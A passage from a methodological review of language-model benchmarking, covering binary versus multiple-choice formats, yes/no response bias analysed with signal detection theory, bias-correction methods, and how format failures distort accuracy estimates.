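| Llama-3.1 8B | 64.6 | 40.6 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.0 | 69.1 | 95.0 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 78.4 | 63.5 | 92.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 59.5 | 96.2 | 79.6 |

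Every model did worse on the binary pairs, even though the odds of guessing right were the same. The losses were generally larger for small models, although GPT-4o lost 25 points on MMLU, slightly more than Llama-3.1 8B. The smallest model was only five points above chance on MMLU.

The scoring rule matters as much as the question's form. Qwen2.5 1.5B judged both statements correctly in 30.3% of the MMLU pairs, so its accuracy on single statements is between 30.3% and 65.2%. It would score 65.2% if it got exactly one statement right in every failed pair, as a model that always answered "true" would. Depending on the scoring rule, the same outputs could make the binary test look easier than multiple choice (65.2%) or much harder (30.3%).

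Pairs also remove clues that the options provide. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, lengthening the right option without adding useful information raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's MMLU score from 60.3% to 89.0%, while lengthening a wrong option lowered it to 36.3%. Multiple-choice tests therefore partly measure skill at picking between options, so a lower score on single statements does not necessarily mean that the model's knowledge has become harder to access.

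TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, moved to a binary format because a model could do well on the older multiple-choice version by picking the odd one out. The older version has one right answer and four or five wrong ones, some of which are paraphrases of each other. The binary version pairs the right answer with one wrong answer, chosen by hand to express the misconception and to match the right answer in length and style where possible.

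Nearly all models scored higher on the binary version. The developers took this as a sign that the extra options had not been giving the answer away. But guessing alone would raise the scores. A model that got 60% with five options would be expected to get 75% with two, even if it knew nothing more. To test whether models had been picking the odd one out, the developers would need to compare the actual rise in scores with the rise expected from guessing.

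Comparisons without a binary version also give mixed results on whether fewer choices make a question easier. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that three leading models scored 12 to 39 points lower when they had to compute an answer than when they chose from a list. Part of that loss may come from having to write a working program. In *ClinEdge* (2026), models assessed the same six medical cases as multiple-choice and free-response questions. In 10 of 42 comparisons, the model passed only the free-response version, and in 6 it passed only the multiple-choice version.

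### When the binary question asks for less

A binary question often replaces a more detailed one, such as how severe a patient's depression is. In *Beyond Scale*, Jia, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared five small models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters with GPT-4, FLAN-T5-XXL and Alpaca-7B on social media posts about mental health. The models judged whether a post showed depression and rated the depression on a four-level scale, using the same data for both tasks. They did the same for suicide risk, with five levels. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

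| | Depression, yes or no | Depression, four levels | Suicide risk, yes or no | Suicide risk, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, average | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Comparison models, average | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Naive baseline | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Both groups of models lost about half their score on the detailed scales, but the baseline lost half or more of its score too. The small models' lead over the baseline fell from 0.12 to 0.09 on depression and stayed at 0.09 on suicide risk, and GPT-4's lead also changed little. Much of the apparent difficulty of the detailed task therefore came from the lower chance of guessing right, although Jia and colleagues conclude that fine distinctions are hard for language models of any size. Correcting for chance is only approximate for F1, but it would still leave the models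 with about half as much measured ability on the detailed scales as on the simpler ones.

The study is also a weak test of how model size affects accuracy. The comparison group's average includes a 7-billion-parameter model, and the group's figures come from earlier research. The paper doesn't report what share of answers were in a valid format, so format failures may account for some of the differences between the groups.

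*GRACE* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in the steps of an argument. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 45.8 out of 100 when it only had to say whether a step was wrong, and 26.9 when it had to name the type of error. Naming an error requires more knowledge than noticing one, so the higher binary score doesn't show that the model could classify errors but was held back by the detailed prompt. The best open-weight model also trailed the best proprietary one by more at naming errors (13.6 points) than at detecting them (4.0 points).

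Models sometimes find binary questions harder than multiple-choice ones. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues tested three hosted models on exam questions about Scrum, a method for organising software teams (*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, 2026). On average, the models correctly answered 94.5% of the multiple-choice questions with one right answer, 88.2% of those with several and 87.5% of the true-or-false questions. They scored lowest on true-or-false questions even though these are the easiest to get right by guessing.

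Each form had only 32 questions, so the seven-point gap amounts to about two questions. The questions also differed between forms, so the gap may have nothing to do with the form. The errors suggest one reason true-or-false questions can be difficult. All three models accepted the statement that the Product Backlog, a team's list of planned work, "might" commit to a Product Goal. The answer key marks it false because Scrum requires that commitment. The answer depended on one word, and the models had no better-worded alternative to compare the statement with.

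### Rerunning models that failed

The most useful study would retest open-weight models that had failed a format requirement, using the same questions in binary form, and measure how much of the change in accuracy came from readable answers, from guessing, and from the changed task. We found no study that does both.

The closest evidence comes from one model in Song and colleagues' arithmetic tests, Llama-3.2 1B. It solved 48.0% of the problems when it could write its own answer. With five options, its reasoning was right 47.0% of the time, but it selected the right option only 11.7% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. With true-or-false questions, its average score rose to 42.3%.

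Even after this 31-point rise, the model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so its accuracy corrected for chance is negative. This means the model was not simply guessing when it didn't know the answer. It may have failed to give a readable choice, or favored some answers too strongly. Song and colleagues list several ways in which models went wrong, including choosing the wrong option after correct work and stopping partway through, but they don't report how often each happened for this model. The 1B model could therefore have had trouble with the format, with matching its result to an option, or with both.

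A model can also give a wrong binary answer when it has the relevant information. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested three Llama-3 models on detecting danger, and none performed well enough to qualify for use. The paper also measured how often each model scored a dangerous case higher than a safe one, which doesn't depend on the cutoff between the two. Chance is 0.5 on this measure; the 1B model scored 0.557 and the 8B model 0.973. The 1B model could barely tell the cases apart, while the 8B model could but put its cutoff in the wrong place. Simplifying the prompt further would not have revealed this difference.

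Researchers have had more success repairing failures without making the question binary. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested 22 open-weight models that had to send each request to the right subject area or reject it as unrelated. Weak models were good at rejecting unrelated requests but often failed to give the right label for the others. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Mistral 7B's score from 81.8 to 90.9 out of 100. The labels stayed the same, so easier guessing can't explain the gain. But the examples may have taught the model about the subject areas as well as the format.

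Changing only the format instructions separates format from ability most clearly. When Galeone and colleagues added a rule against code fences to GPT-4o's prompt, its output accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 0% to 95.2%, about the same as its earlier task accuracy. The task had not changed and the problems had no options to guess from, so nearly all of the gain came from making correct answers readable.

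## How a preference for "yes" or "no" distorts binary results

A yes-or-no prompt can make every output readable and still produce a misleading score, because a model may favour one answer whatever the question. This is called response bias. Suppose a test has 100 true statements and 100 false ones, and a model answers "yes" to 95 of the true statements and 85 of the false. It gets 95 + 15 = 110 of the 200 right, or 55%, which is barely better than guessing.

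Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates ability from bias. It assumes that some statements seem truer to the model than others, and that the model answers "yes" to any statement above a cutoff. Ability is the distance between the average true statement and the average false one, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true statements that the model answers with "yes", F is the same share for false statements, and z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Here

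d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.85) = 1.645 − 1.036 ≈ 0.61

An unbiased model with the same d′ would have its cutoff halfway between the two averages. Its accuracy would be Φ(d′/2), or about 62%, where Φ is the inverse of z. Corrected for chance, that is 24% instead of 10%, so the bias reduced the model's measured ability by more than half.

A second model might answer "yes" to 55% of the true statements and 45% of the false ones. It would score the same 55% as the first model, but its d′ would be only 0.25 and it would have no bias to remove.

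The 62% is only an estimate. It assumes that true and false statements both follow normal curves of equal width, and it is sensitive to small changes when the rate of "yes" answers is near 0% or 100%. If the first model had answered "yes" to 97 of the true statements instead of 95, its accuracy would have risen by one point, but the estimate would have risen from 62% to 66%.

### Uneven mixes of true and false statements

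A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test but can look skilled on an unbalanced one. The table shows how the first model above would score with different mixes of correct "yes" and "no" answers.

| True statements in the test | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Biased model | Same ability, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 87% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 62% |
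| 25% | 25% | 75% | 35% | 62% |

When 90% of the statements are true, removing the bias would lower the model's score by 25 points. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones:

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

On balanced accuracy, the biased model scores 55% with any mix of "yes" and "no" questions, and a constant answer scores 50%. But balanced accuracy does not undo the bias, since the same model would score 62% with a better cutoff.

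Turning multiple-choice questions into binary ones easily produces an uneven mix, because each four-option question yields one true statement and three false ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, converted questions that models had answered correctly in every order of the options. On medical questions, with two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B judged 92.8% of the true statements correctly but only 36.8% of the false ones. With one true statement for every three false ones, it would score about 51%, while always answering "no" would score 75%. GPT-4o's results were closer together, at 89.9% and 80.4%. These models are old now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

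Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation other than a preference for "yes": the models had picked the least incorrect option while still regarding some of the others as partly correct. Signal detection partly supports this, since a better cutoff would raise Llama's balanced accuracy from 65% to only about 71%, even though the model had chosen the right option every time. A model can choose among four options just by ranking them, but to judge single statements it needs a cutoff that works across all the questions.

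### Moving the cutoff

Evaluators of open-weight models can correct for bias using the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested this on 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. The models have 3 to 70 billion parameters, and half are base models and half are instruction-tuned. The questions had two, three or four permitted answers, and each answer was correct equally often.

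They measured bias as the total variation distance between the answer key and the model's answers:

bias = ½ × Σ |G(x) − M(x)|

G(x) is the share of questions whose correct answer is x, and M(x) is the share that the model answered with x. For balanced yes-or-no questions, the difference between G(x) and M(x) is how far the model's share of "yes" answers is from 0.5, so it can be at most 0.5.

To correct the bias, Bhatt and Ivanova took 100 calibration questions, with each answer correct equally often, and averaged the log probability of each answer. They then subtracted these averages from the model's log probabilities on the remaining questions:

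corrected score(x) = log P(x | question) − average log P(x | calibration question)

Suppose "yes" averages −2.5 on the calibration questions and "no" averages −0.5. On a new question, the model gives "yes" −1.2 and "no" −0.9, so its uncorrected answer is "no". Subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 1.3 and −0.4, and the answer becomes "yes", because "yes" was much more probable than usual for this model. The calibration set has to be balanced, or the averages would also reflect real differences between the questions.

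The table gives results for the two versions of Llama 3.1-8B, with an instruction and two worked examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Base, before → after (%) | Instruction-tuned, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI, short reading questions (yes/no) | 59.0 → 87.9 | 86.6 → 88.7 |
| Arithmetic (yes/no) | 74.2 → 86.6 | 78.8 → 84.6 |
| COMPS, properties of things (yes/no) | 79.0 → 87.0 | 86.3 → 86.3 |
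| EWoK, everyday situations (yes/no) | 65.9 → 72.5 | 75.0 → 75.5 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another (three labels) | 49.0 → 54.4 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics (four letters) | 52.1 → 52.3 | 56.5 → 56.1 |

The largest gain was 28.9 points, for the base model on bAbI. Its bias there was 0.410, so it gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions. If that answer was "no", as was usual on the yes-or-no sets, its 59.0% accuracy implies that nearly all its "yes" answers were correct, but that it said "yes" to only about 18% of the questions where "yes" was right.

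The correction also reduces the instruction-tuned model's lead over the other version on bAbI from 27.6 points to 0.8. Most of the original lead therefore came from a better-placed cutoff rather than better reading.

On MMLU, the correction changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.3 points across the four subject groups. The models already spread their answers fairly evenly over the four letters, so there was little bias to remove. An evaluator who replaces a four-option question with a binary one may therefore introduce a bias.

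A correction developed for one model or prompt rarely worked for another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. With 500 calibration questions, 10.4% of transfers between models in the same family succeeded, as did 10.4% of transfers between prompts and 21.9% of transfers between datasets. This criterion is strict where there was almost no gain to keep, as on MMLU. But averaged over all attempts, transfers between models or prompts left accuracy unchanged and slightly increased the bias.

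Methods that avoid calibration questions can also fail. An older one estimates the bias by replacing the question with "N/A" or other empty content. It raised the base Llama model's bAbI score by 11.8 points but lowered its MMLU scores by 9.5 to 14.0. Averaging over a batch of ordinary test questions worked about as well as RBCorr and needs no answer key, but the batch must be reasonably balanced.

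### Which way models lean

Language models do not lean consistently towards "yes" or "no", unlike people, who tend to agree with statements in surveys, a habit called acquiescence. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open-weight models in an earlier study, *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. All four model families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS when the prompt contained only the question. On EWoK, three of the four leaned towards "no". Adding an instruction and two examples switched the MPT family from "yes" to "no" on COMPS. Instruction-tuned versions were less biased on average than their base models.

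In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found large biases in both directions among newer models. They tested 29 models on what follows from sentences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if someone is probably going to a party, it follows that they might go, but not that they certainly will. The table separates the questions by their correct answer.

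| Model | Accuracy where "yes" is right (%) | Accuracy where "no" is right (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 93.8 | 9.5 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 87.9 | 13.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 57.6 | 41.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.5 | 76.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.4 | 84.3 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 23.3 | 89.5 | 56.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 28.8 | 88.6 | 58.7 |

The preferred answer varied even within a model family. Qwen3 leaned towards "yes" at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and towards "no" at 4, 14 and 32 billion.

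Qwen3 4B also shows that perfectly formatted answers can be biased. It broke the yes-or-no format in up to 96% of unconstrained outputs, so Hasan and colleagues used constrained decoding to restrict it to those two words. They argue that this cannot have created the bias, because both answers remained available. But it may have, because constrained decoding compares two tokens that the model may have been unlikely to produce otherwise, and one of them can be more probable for reasons unrelated to the question.

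*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that models generally lean towards "no" in English. Braun gave five models legal texts with a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", then rephrased the choice as a yes-or-no question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers equivalent to "no" rose from 14% to 41% in English and from 41% to 95% in German, but fell from 55% to 39% in Polish. The label prompt always listed the equivalent of "yes" first, so some of the English shift may have occurred because the model favoured the first option in that prompt.

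Braun's other evidence is that models also often answered "no" when asked whether they disagreed, but this does not establish a general preference for "no". A model that answered "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" consistently would say "yes" to exactly one of them for each text, and so half the time overall. In English, Llama-3.1-8B said "yes" 63% of the time, three of the other models 60% to 65%, and GPT-4o 49%. Llama may partly have overlooked the "dis" in "disagree", since it said "yes" to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" questions.

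The clearest evidence for such a preference comes from larger models. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models about moral stories in six languages, using opposite questions such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" Every model leaned towards "no" in every language, by 11 points on average. With a bias of that size, a model whose judgements were evenly split would say "yes" to only 39% of the questions in either wording. The size of the bias depended on the combination of model and language. None of the eight was a small open-weight model, so an evaluator testing one still has to measure whether it leans towards "yes" or "no".

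### The same problem on rating scales

Personality tests show how much response format can matter when there is no answer key. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two such tests to 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five characters and rated statements on a five-point scale. The researchers used five equivalent versions of each character description, the instruction, each statement and the option labels (such as 1–5 or A–E), which gave 3,125 prompts per statement across the five characters. They reworded the character descriptions on their own and based most of the other versions on published work.

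They then calculated how much of the explained variation in the answers came from changes that should not matter:

artefact share = variation from wording, instructions and labels / (that variation + variation from the character)

For most models and most statements, the share was above 50%. On the second test, which covers traits such as narcissism, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models. These figures combine all four kinds of irrelevant change, so they overstate the effect of the response format alone, but changing the instruction or the option labels usually moved the answers further than rewording the character description or the statement. The short character descriptions may also have included too little about the traits being tested, which would raise the share.

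Keeping to the permitted answers did not make a model's ratings stable. Qwen3 8B gave 99.9% of its probability to permitted answers on the first test, but its distribution over the five ratings shifted by an average of 0.63 scale points between equivalent prompts. Ministral 8B gave only 66.5% to permitted answers and had almost the same instability, 0.64. The original abstract of *The Unsampled Truth* concluded that models with a high artefact share mainly reflect compliance with the prompt, but the later version offers this only as a possible explanation.

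Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured response bias more directly in 56 models. Their personality test contains statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and reject the second, while a respondent who favours high numbers will rate both highly. For a five-point scale with midpoint 3, they estimate

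trait = 3 + (average on direct statements − average on reversed statements) / 2

bias = (average on direct statements + average on reversed statements) / 2 − 3

A model that rates everything 4 gets a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. Bias makes up a larger share of the differences when models have similar traits, so these figures don't show how much of each answer it determined. Still, five models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3-3B, gave every statement the same number. Among the open models, bias declined only weakly with size.

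### Checking a binary result

The first safeguard is to use equal numbers of true and false items, preferably in matched pairs. Bhatt and Ivanova's arithmetic set, for example, pairs a question about whether 2 plus 4 equals 6 with one about whether it equals 4. If a model then treats true and false items differently, differences in topic or style can't be the cause.

Zhao and colleagues give credit for a true-or-false pair only when both answers are right, which penalises bias heavily. The model at the start of this section accepts 85% of false statements, so it could get at most 15% of pairs right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Small models' low pair scores may therefore partly reflect a misplaced cutoff.

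A second check is to reverse the question so that the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". For example, "Is it true that plants take in carbon dioxide?" can become "Is it false that plants take in carbon dioxide?" A model that answers "yes" to both is inconsistent, but it may have misread the reversed question rather than had a preference for "yes".

Adding "not" is a poor way to reverse a question. "Is it not correct that plants take in carbon dioxide?" can sound like a request for agreement, so a "yes" can mean that plants do take it in. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%. Gemma 4 12B fell from 77.6% to 13.7%, far below chance, which suggests that it mostly answered as if the "not" were absent. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared a reply's opening word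 with the rest of the sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

An evaluator can also test for a preference between labels by letting A stand for "yes" and B for "no", then exchanging them. If the model keeps choosing A, it is following the letter or its position. In Huang and colleagues' work, models given lettered answers slightly favoured the second option, and also the option that repeated a term from the question. Exchanging the letters would not remove the preference for repeated terms, so the evaluator has to reverse the wording as well.

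Balanced accuracy is more informative when reported with the two accuracies it averages. Hasan and colleagues instead rank models by the lower of the two, and conclude that only 9 of 29 models beat random chance. That measure mixes ability with bias, so it places Gemma 3 270M (41.3%) above Granite 3.2 8B (28.8%), although Gemma's balanced accuracy is no better than guessing and Granite's is 58.7%. By the signal detection formula, Granite would reach about 63% without its preference for "no".

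## Telling a format failure from missing ability

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) tested language models on how text looks and sounds. Each prompt listed up to 50 short texts labelled A or B, and the model had to label one more. In one of the ten tasks, every text in group A ended with a punctuation mark. Smaller open models, including LLaMA 7B and Mistral, seldom replied with A or B. Lee and Lim wrote that these models "almost always didn't understand the task" and left them out of the final analysis.

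The models did not follow the instruction to reply with one letter, but we can't tell from the outputs whether they had spotted the pattern. Replies were limited to five tokens, so a model that began "This text ends with a full stop, so" would have been cut off before it gave the letter. The instruction also came after the last "Label:", so the prompt no longer ended where a letter was the natural next token. Lee and Lim describe many replies as irrelevant or off-topic, which counts against the models, but five tokens are very little to judge by.

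A small model could easily have both failed at the format and missed the pattern. GPT-3.5 replied with letters and still averaged only 52.3%, when guessing would earn 50%.

Nous Hermes Yi 34B had similar symptoms but stayed in the results. It averaged 30.7%, and only 4.0% on recognising palindromes. Guessing, or always answering A, would score about 50% on these balanced tests, so many of Yi's outputs probably contained no readable letter. If its readable answers were right half the time, about 39% of its outputs were unreadable. A version of the model with added image training averaged 54.9%, and Lee and Lim attribute the gain mainly to better instruction following.

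### How much the unread answers could matter

In the formula for task accuracy, T = v × a + (1 − v) × h, the evaluator doesn't know h, the share of unread outputs that contain a correct answer. Since h must lie between 0 and 1,

v × a ≤ T ≤ v × a + (1 − v)

For the hypothetical model X, with v = 0.6 and a = 0.8, this range is 48% to 88%. Its width is 1 − v, the share of unread outputs, however accurate the readable ones are.

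Lee and Lim skipped one experiment with Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral because the models failed to understand the task in more than 70% of cases, so v, the share of readable answers, was below 0.3. If v was 0.3 and half the readable answers were right, task accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. Guessing would score 50%, in the middle of that range, so the results can't show whether these models could do the task.

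The range is much narrower when few answers are missing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) applies these bounds to 8,640 tasks, 185 of which had no answer. Accuracy is 83.46% if the missing answers are all counted as wrong, 85.60% if they are all counted as right, and 85.29% if they are dropped.

Dropping incomplete results can also produce an impossible score. The same tasks came in 1,440 groups of six, and one measure gave credit only if all six answers were right. The score on this measure must be between 34.86% and 36.53%, whatever the missing answers were, but dropping the 144 incomplete groups gives 38.73%. This is too high because 120 of the dropped groups already contained a wrong answer and should have counted as failures.

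Even for single questions, accuracy among valid outputs isn't a fair estimate of task accuracy. The difference between the two is

a − T = (1 − v) × (a − h)

so they match only if every output is valid or the unread outputs are right as often as the readable ones. If the format fails mostly on hard questions, the valid outputs make the model look better than it is.

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) directly measures this effect. Qwen3.6-Plus had to answer even when it used up its reasoning budget, so all its runs produced readable answers. The 14% of runs that hit the limit were 56.4% accurate and the rest were 78.4% accurate, for an overall accuracy of 75.3%. Dropping the runs that hit the limit would have overstated accuracy by 3 points, and counting them as wrong would have understated it by 8. The lower accuracy of these runs may partly reflect unfinished reasoning rather than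 harder questions. The study dropped over-length outputs from other models, so those models' scores may be slightly too high.

Unreadable answers can also distort a comparison between two conditions. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgements, found no readable "yes" or "no" in 7.09% of 84,088 outputs. This rate differed between test conditions by more than chance would explain, so which answers were missing could account for part of any difference in the results. To check this, the author filled in all the unreadable answers in two extreme ways that pushed the result in opposite directions.

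Most of the unreadable answers came from two models. One, Qwen3 30B, gave no readable answer in 28.4% of its outputs and often began with phrases such as "This depends on". Such a reply may not contain a hidden "yes" or "no", so h can be low even when the model has understood the question.

### Reading and re-marking the outputs

The simplest way to estimate h is to read a random sample of the unread outputs. The reader should write down which answer each output gives before looking at the answer key, because a vague reply can look right to someone who already knows the answer. Outputs that give no answer and outputs that stop at the token limit should go in separate groups because they need different fixes.

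A small sample is often enough. Suppose a reader checks 50 of model X's unread outputs and finds the right answer in 35 of them. Then h is about 0.7, and task accuracy is about 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 76%. The standard error from sampling the unread outputs is

(1 − v) × √(h × (1 − h) / n) = 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 2.6 points

This narrows the possible range from 40 points to about 10, roughly 71% to 81%. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator also has to compare h with the score from guessing. SmolLM2 135M's unread answers on ARC-Challenge did not beat that score.

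Once the reader knows what went wrong, a program or another language model can re-mark the remaining outputs. But re-marking can give credit for something the test was designed to exclude. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total, then write only the new total between two tags.

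The researchers counted missing tags and invalid numbers separately from wrong totals. These format failures occurred in around 10% of outputs, except for Qwen3-8B, which failed more often because it wrote sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" between the tags. A lenient parser could have extracted the 90, but the test did not allow written working, so accepting this answer would have given Qwen3-8B an advantage over models that followed the rule.

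The researchers conclude that format failures were not the main reason models failed on long tasks. Their experiments on individual turns support this. When they inserted wrong but correctly formatted totals into the earlier conversation, the models made more mistakes in later turns. Gemma 3 4B started breaking the format late in the conversation, when it ran out of space for text, but its accuracy had fallen much earlier.

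The conclusion is less certain for whole tasks, where a single bad turn counts as failure. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached turn 15 without a mistake in fewer than half the tasks. Breaking the format in a random 5% of turns would be enough to cause that, since 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%. The effect would be smaller if the failures were concentrated in a few conversations. An evaluator therefore needs to know how format failures are distributed, as well as how common they are.

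### Changing only the format

A model's outputs don't show what it would have written with a different prompt, but an evaluator can find out by keeping the questions the same and changing only how the model has to answer.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury used a base prompt and three paraphrases of it to have eight open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to return JSON with the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. The researchers looked for a category even in malformed outputs, so they could compare the models' classifications separately from the format.

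The last column below gives the share of items that kept the same category when the base prompt was paraphrased, as a range over the three paraphrases.

| Model | JSON found, base prompt (%) | Paraphrase 1 (%) | Paraphrase 2 (%) | Paraphrase 3 (%) | Same category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 | 94.1–95.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 | 82.7–93.9 |
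| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 90.8–92.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 | 20.4–35.4 |

Two of the paraphrases cut Qwen's valid JSON output by two-thirds but hardly changed its choice of category. With the unchanged base prompt, Qwen gave the same category in all three runs 97.7% of the time, so rewording added only a little to the ordinary variation between runs. This is good evidence of a format failure, but the study measured agreement between prompts rather than accuracy, so the model could have been consistently wrong.

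The paraphrases did not all specify exactly the same format. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 require a "list" of key phrases. Paraphrases 1 and 3 omit that word, and Qwen failed only with those two. In one example, it wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that mark a list in JSON. Qwen's failures may come from a missing instruction rather than from harmless rewording. This doesn't explain Llama's results, since Llama did well with paraphrase 3 and badly with paraphrase 2.

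Maiti and Chowdhury conclude that rewording affected Olmo's decisions as well as its format. But even with the base prompt unchanged, Olmo gave the same category in all three runs only 34.0% of the time, about as often as it produced JSON in all three (34.7%). Many of its outputs may have contained no category to compare, perhaps because they reached the 150-token limit. If so, the low agreement would come from incomplete outputs rather than changes in its decisions.

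A format that works on one dataset may also fail on another. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) compares answers given as codes with answers given as labels. On the FEVEROUS dataset, 14.0% of Llama's cases included an unreadable answer when it used codes, compared with 8.2% when it used labels. On SciFact, codes failed less often, at 2.4% compared with 14.9% for labels. Qwen stayed below 0.2% in every test. To rule out format failures, an evaluator should therefore try more than one format on the same dataset.

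### When the format is only part of the problem

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind published medical reviews and asked 284 questions about whether one treatment led to a higher or lower rate of some outcome than another. The models could reason first but had to finish with one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, or one of two ways to say that the evidence was too weak.

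OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model, never gave a permitted answer, so its task accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, although Polzak and colleagues say that it got every question wrong. Seven other models, including the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, gave a permitted answer less than 60% of the time.

Format failures do not explain all the low scores. On average, only 58.1% of valid outputs were correct. Two versions of Llama 3.3 70B always gave a permitted answer, but no model in the study got more than 62.4% of the questions right. Better formatting would help some models a great deal, though not enough to solve the task.

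A second prompt had the models summarise each article before answering. The permitted answers stayed the same, but scores rose for the five models that had done worst, including OpenBioLLM 8B. So OpenBioLLM 8B could produce valid answers in some conditions. The second prompt also asked for more analysis and let the models answer from a shorter text, so the higher scores could come from better formatting, better understanding or both. DeepSeek V3, the best model with the original prompt, lost nearly 20 points with the second.

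Long inputs may have caused some of the failures. When the researchers supplied only the articles' abstracts, most of the weakest models improved, and HuatuoGPT-o1 70B gained 24.8 points. An evaluator would need the valid rates for both versions to tell whether the shorter input improved formatting or accuracy on the task itself. If the valid rate rose but accuracy among valid outputs stayed the same, the shorter input would mainly have helped the model follow the format.

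Polzak and colleagues found that medical fine-tuning did not improve performance and usually made it worse. But all four medical models were among the eight with valid rates below 60%, so some of that loss may have come from failures to follow the answer format rather than from weaker medical reasoning.

Changing the order of the questions can produce even larger losses. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) tested six open models on quiz questions, first one at a time and then in lists of 10 to 300. Each question in a list came with an instruction saying which one to answer next. In some lists that was the following question, and in others it was one further away. The model had to write all its answers in the right order, separated by commas.

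The table gives the average accuracy, with the median for the lists in brackets.

| Model | One question at a time (%) | List in printed order (%) | List with jumps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 55.7 | 27.2 (14.1) | 1.8 (0.7) |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 67.1 | 34.4 (24.2) | 8.3 (2.2) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 (0) | 4.9 (0.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 (76.3) | 13.9 (2.9) |

Missing knowledge can't explain these losses, because the models answered many of the same questions correctly when they saw them one at a time. gpt-oss-20b got nothing right on at least half the lists in printed order, although each list had ten or more questions and it normally answered 73% correctly. The researchers compared the answers position by position, so one missing answer near the start could have made all the later ones count as wrong.

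Jaffe and colleagues also checked whether a wrong answer was the right answer to another question in the list. Reicin (2026), in *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, attributes roughly 33% to 60% of failures to answering in the wrong order. These are format failures if the test is meant to measure quiz knowledge, but they show missing ability if it is meant to measure following steps in order.

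With the original prompt for lists with jumps, the models attempted only about 21% of the steps. Better prompts raised that share to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%. The models wrote longer lists but still struggled to put the answers in the right order.

### Looking at probabilities and internal states

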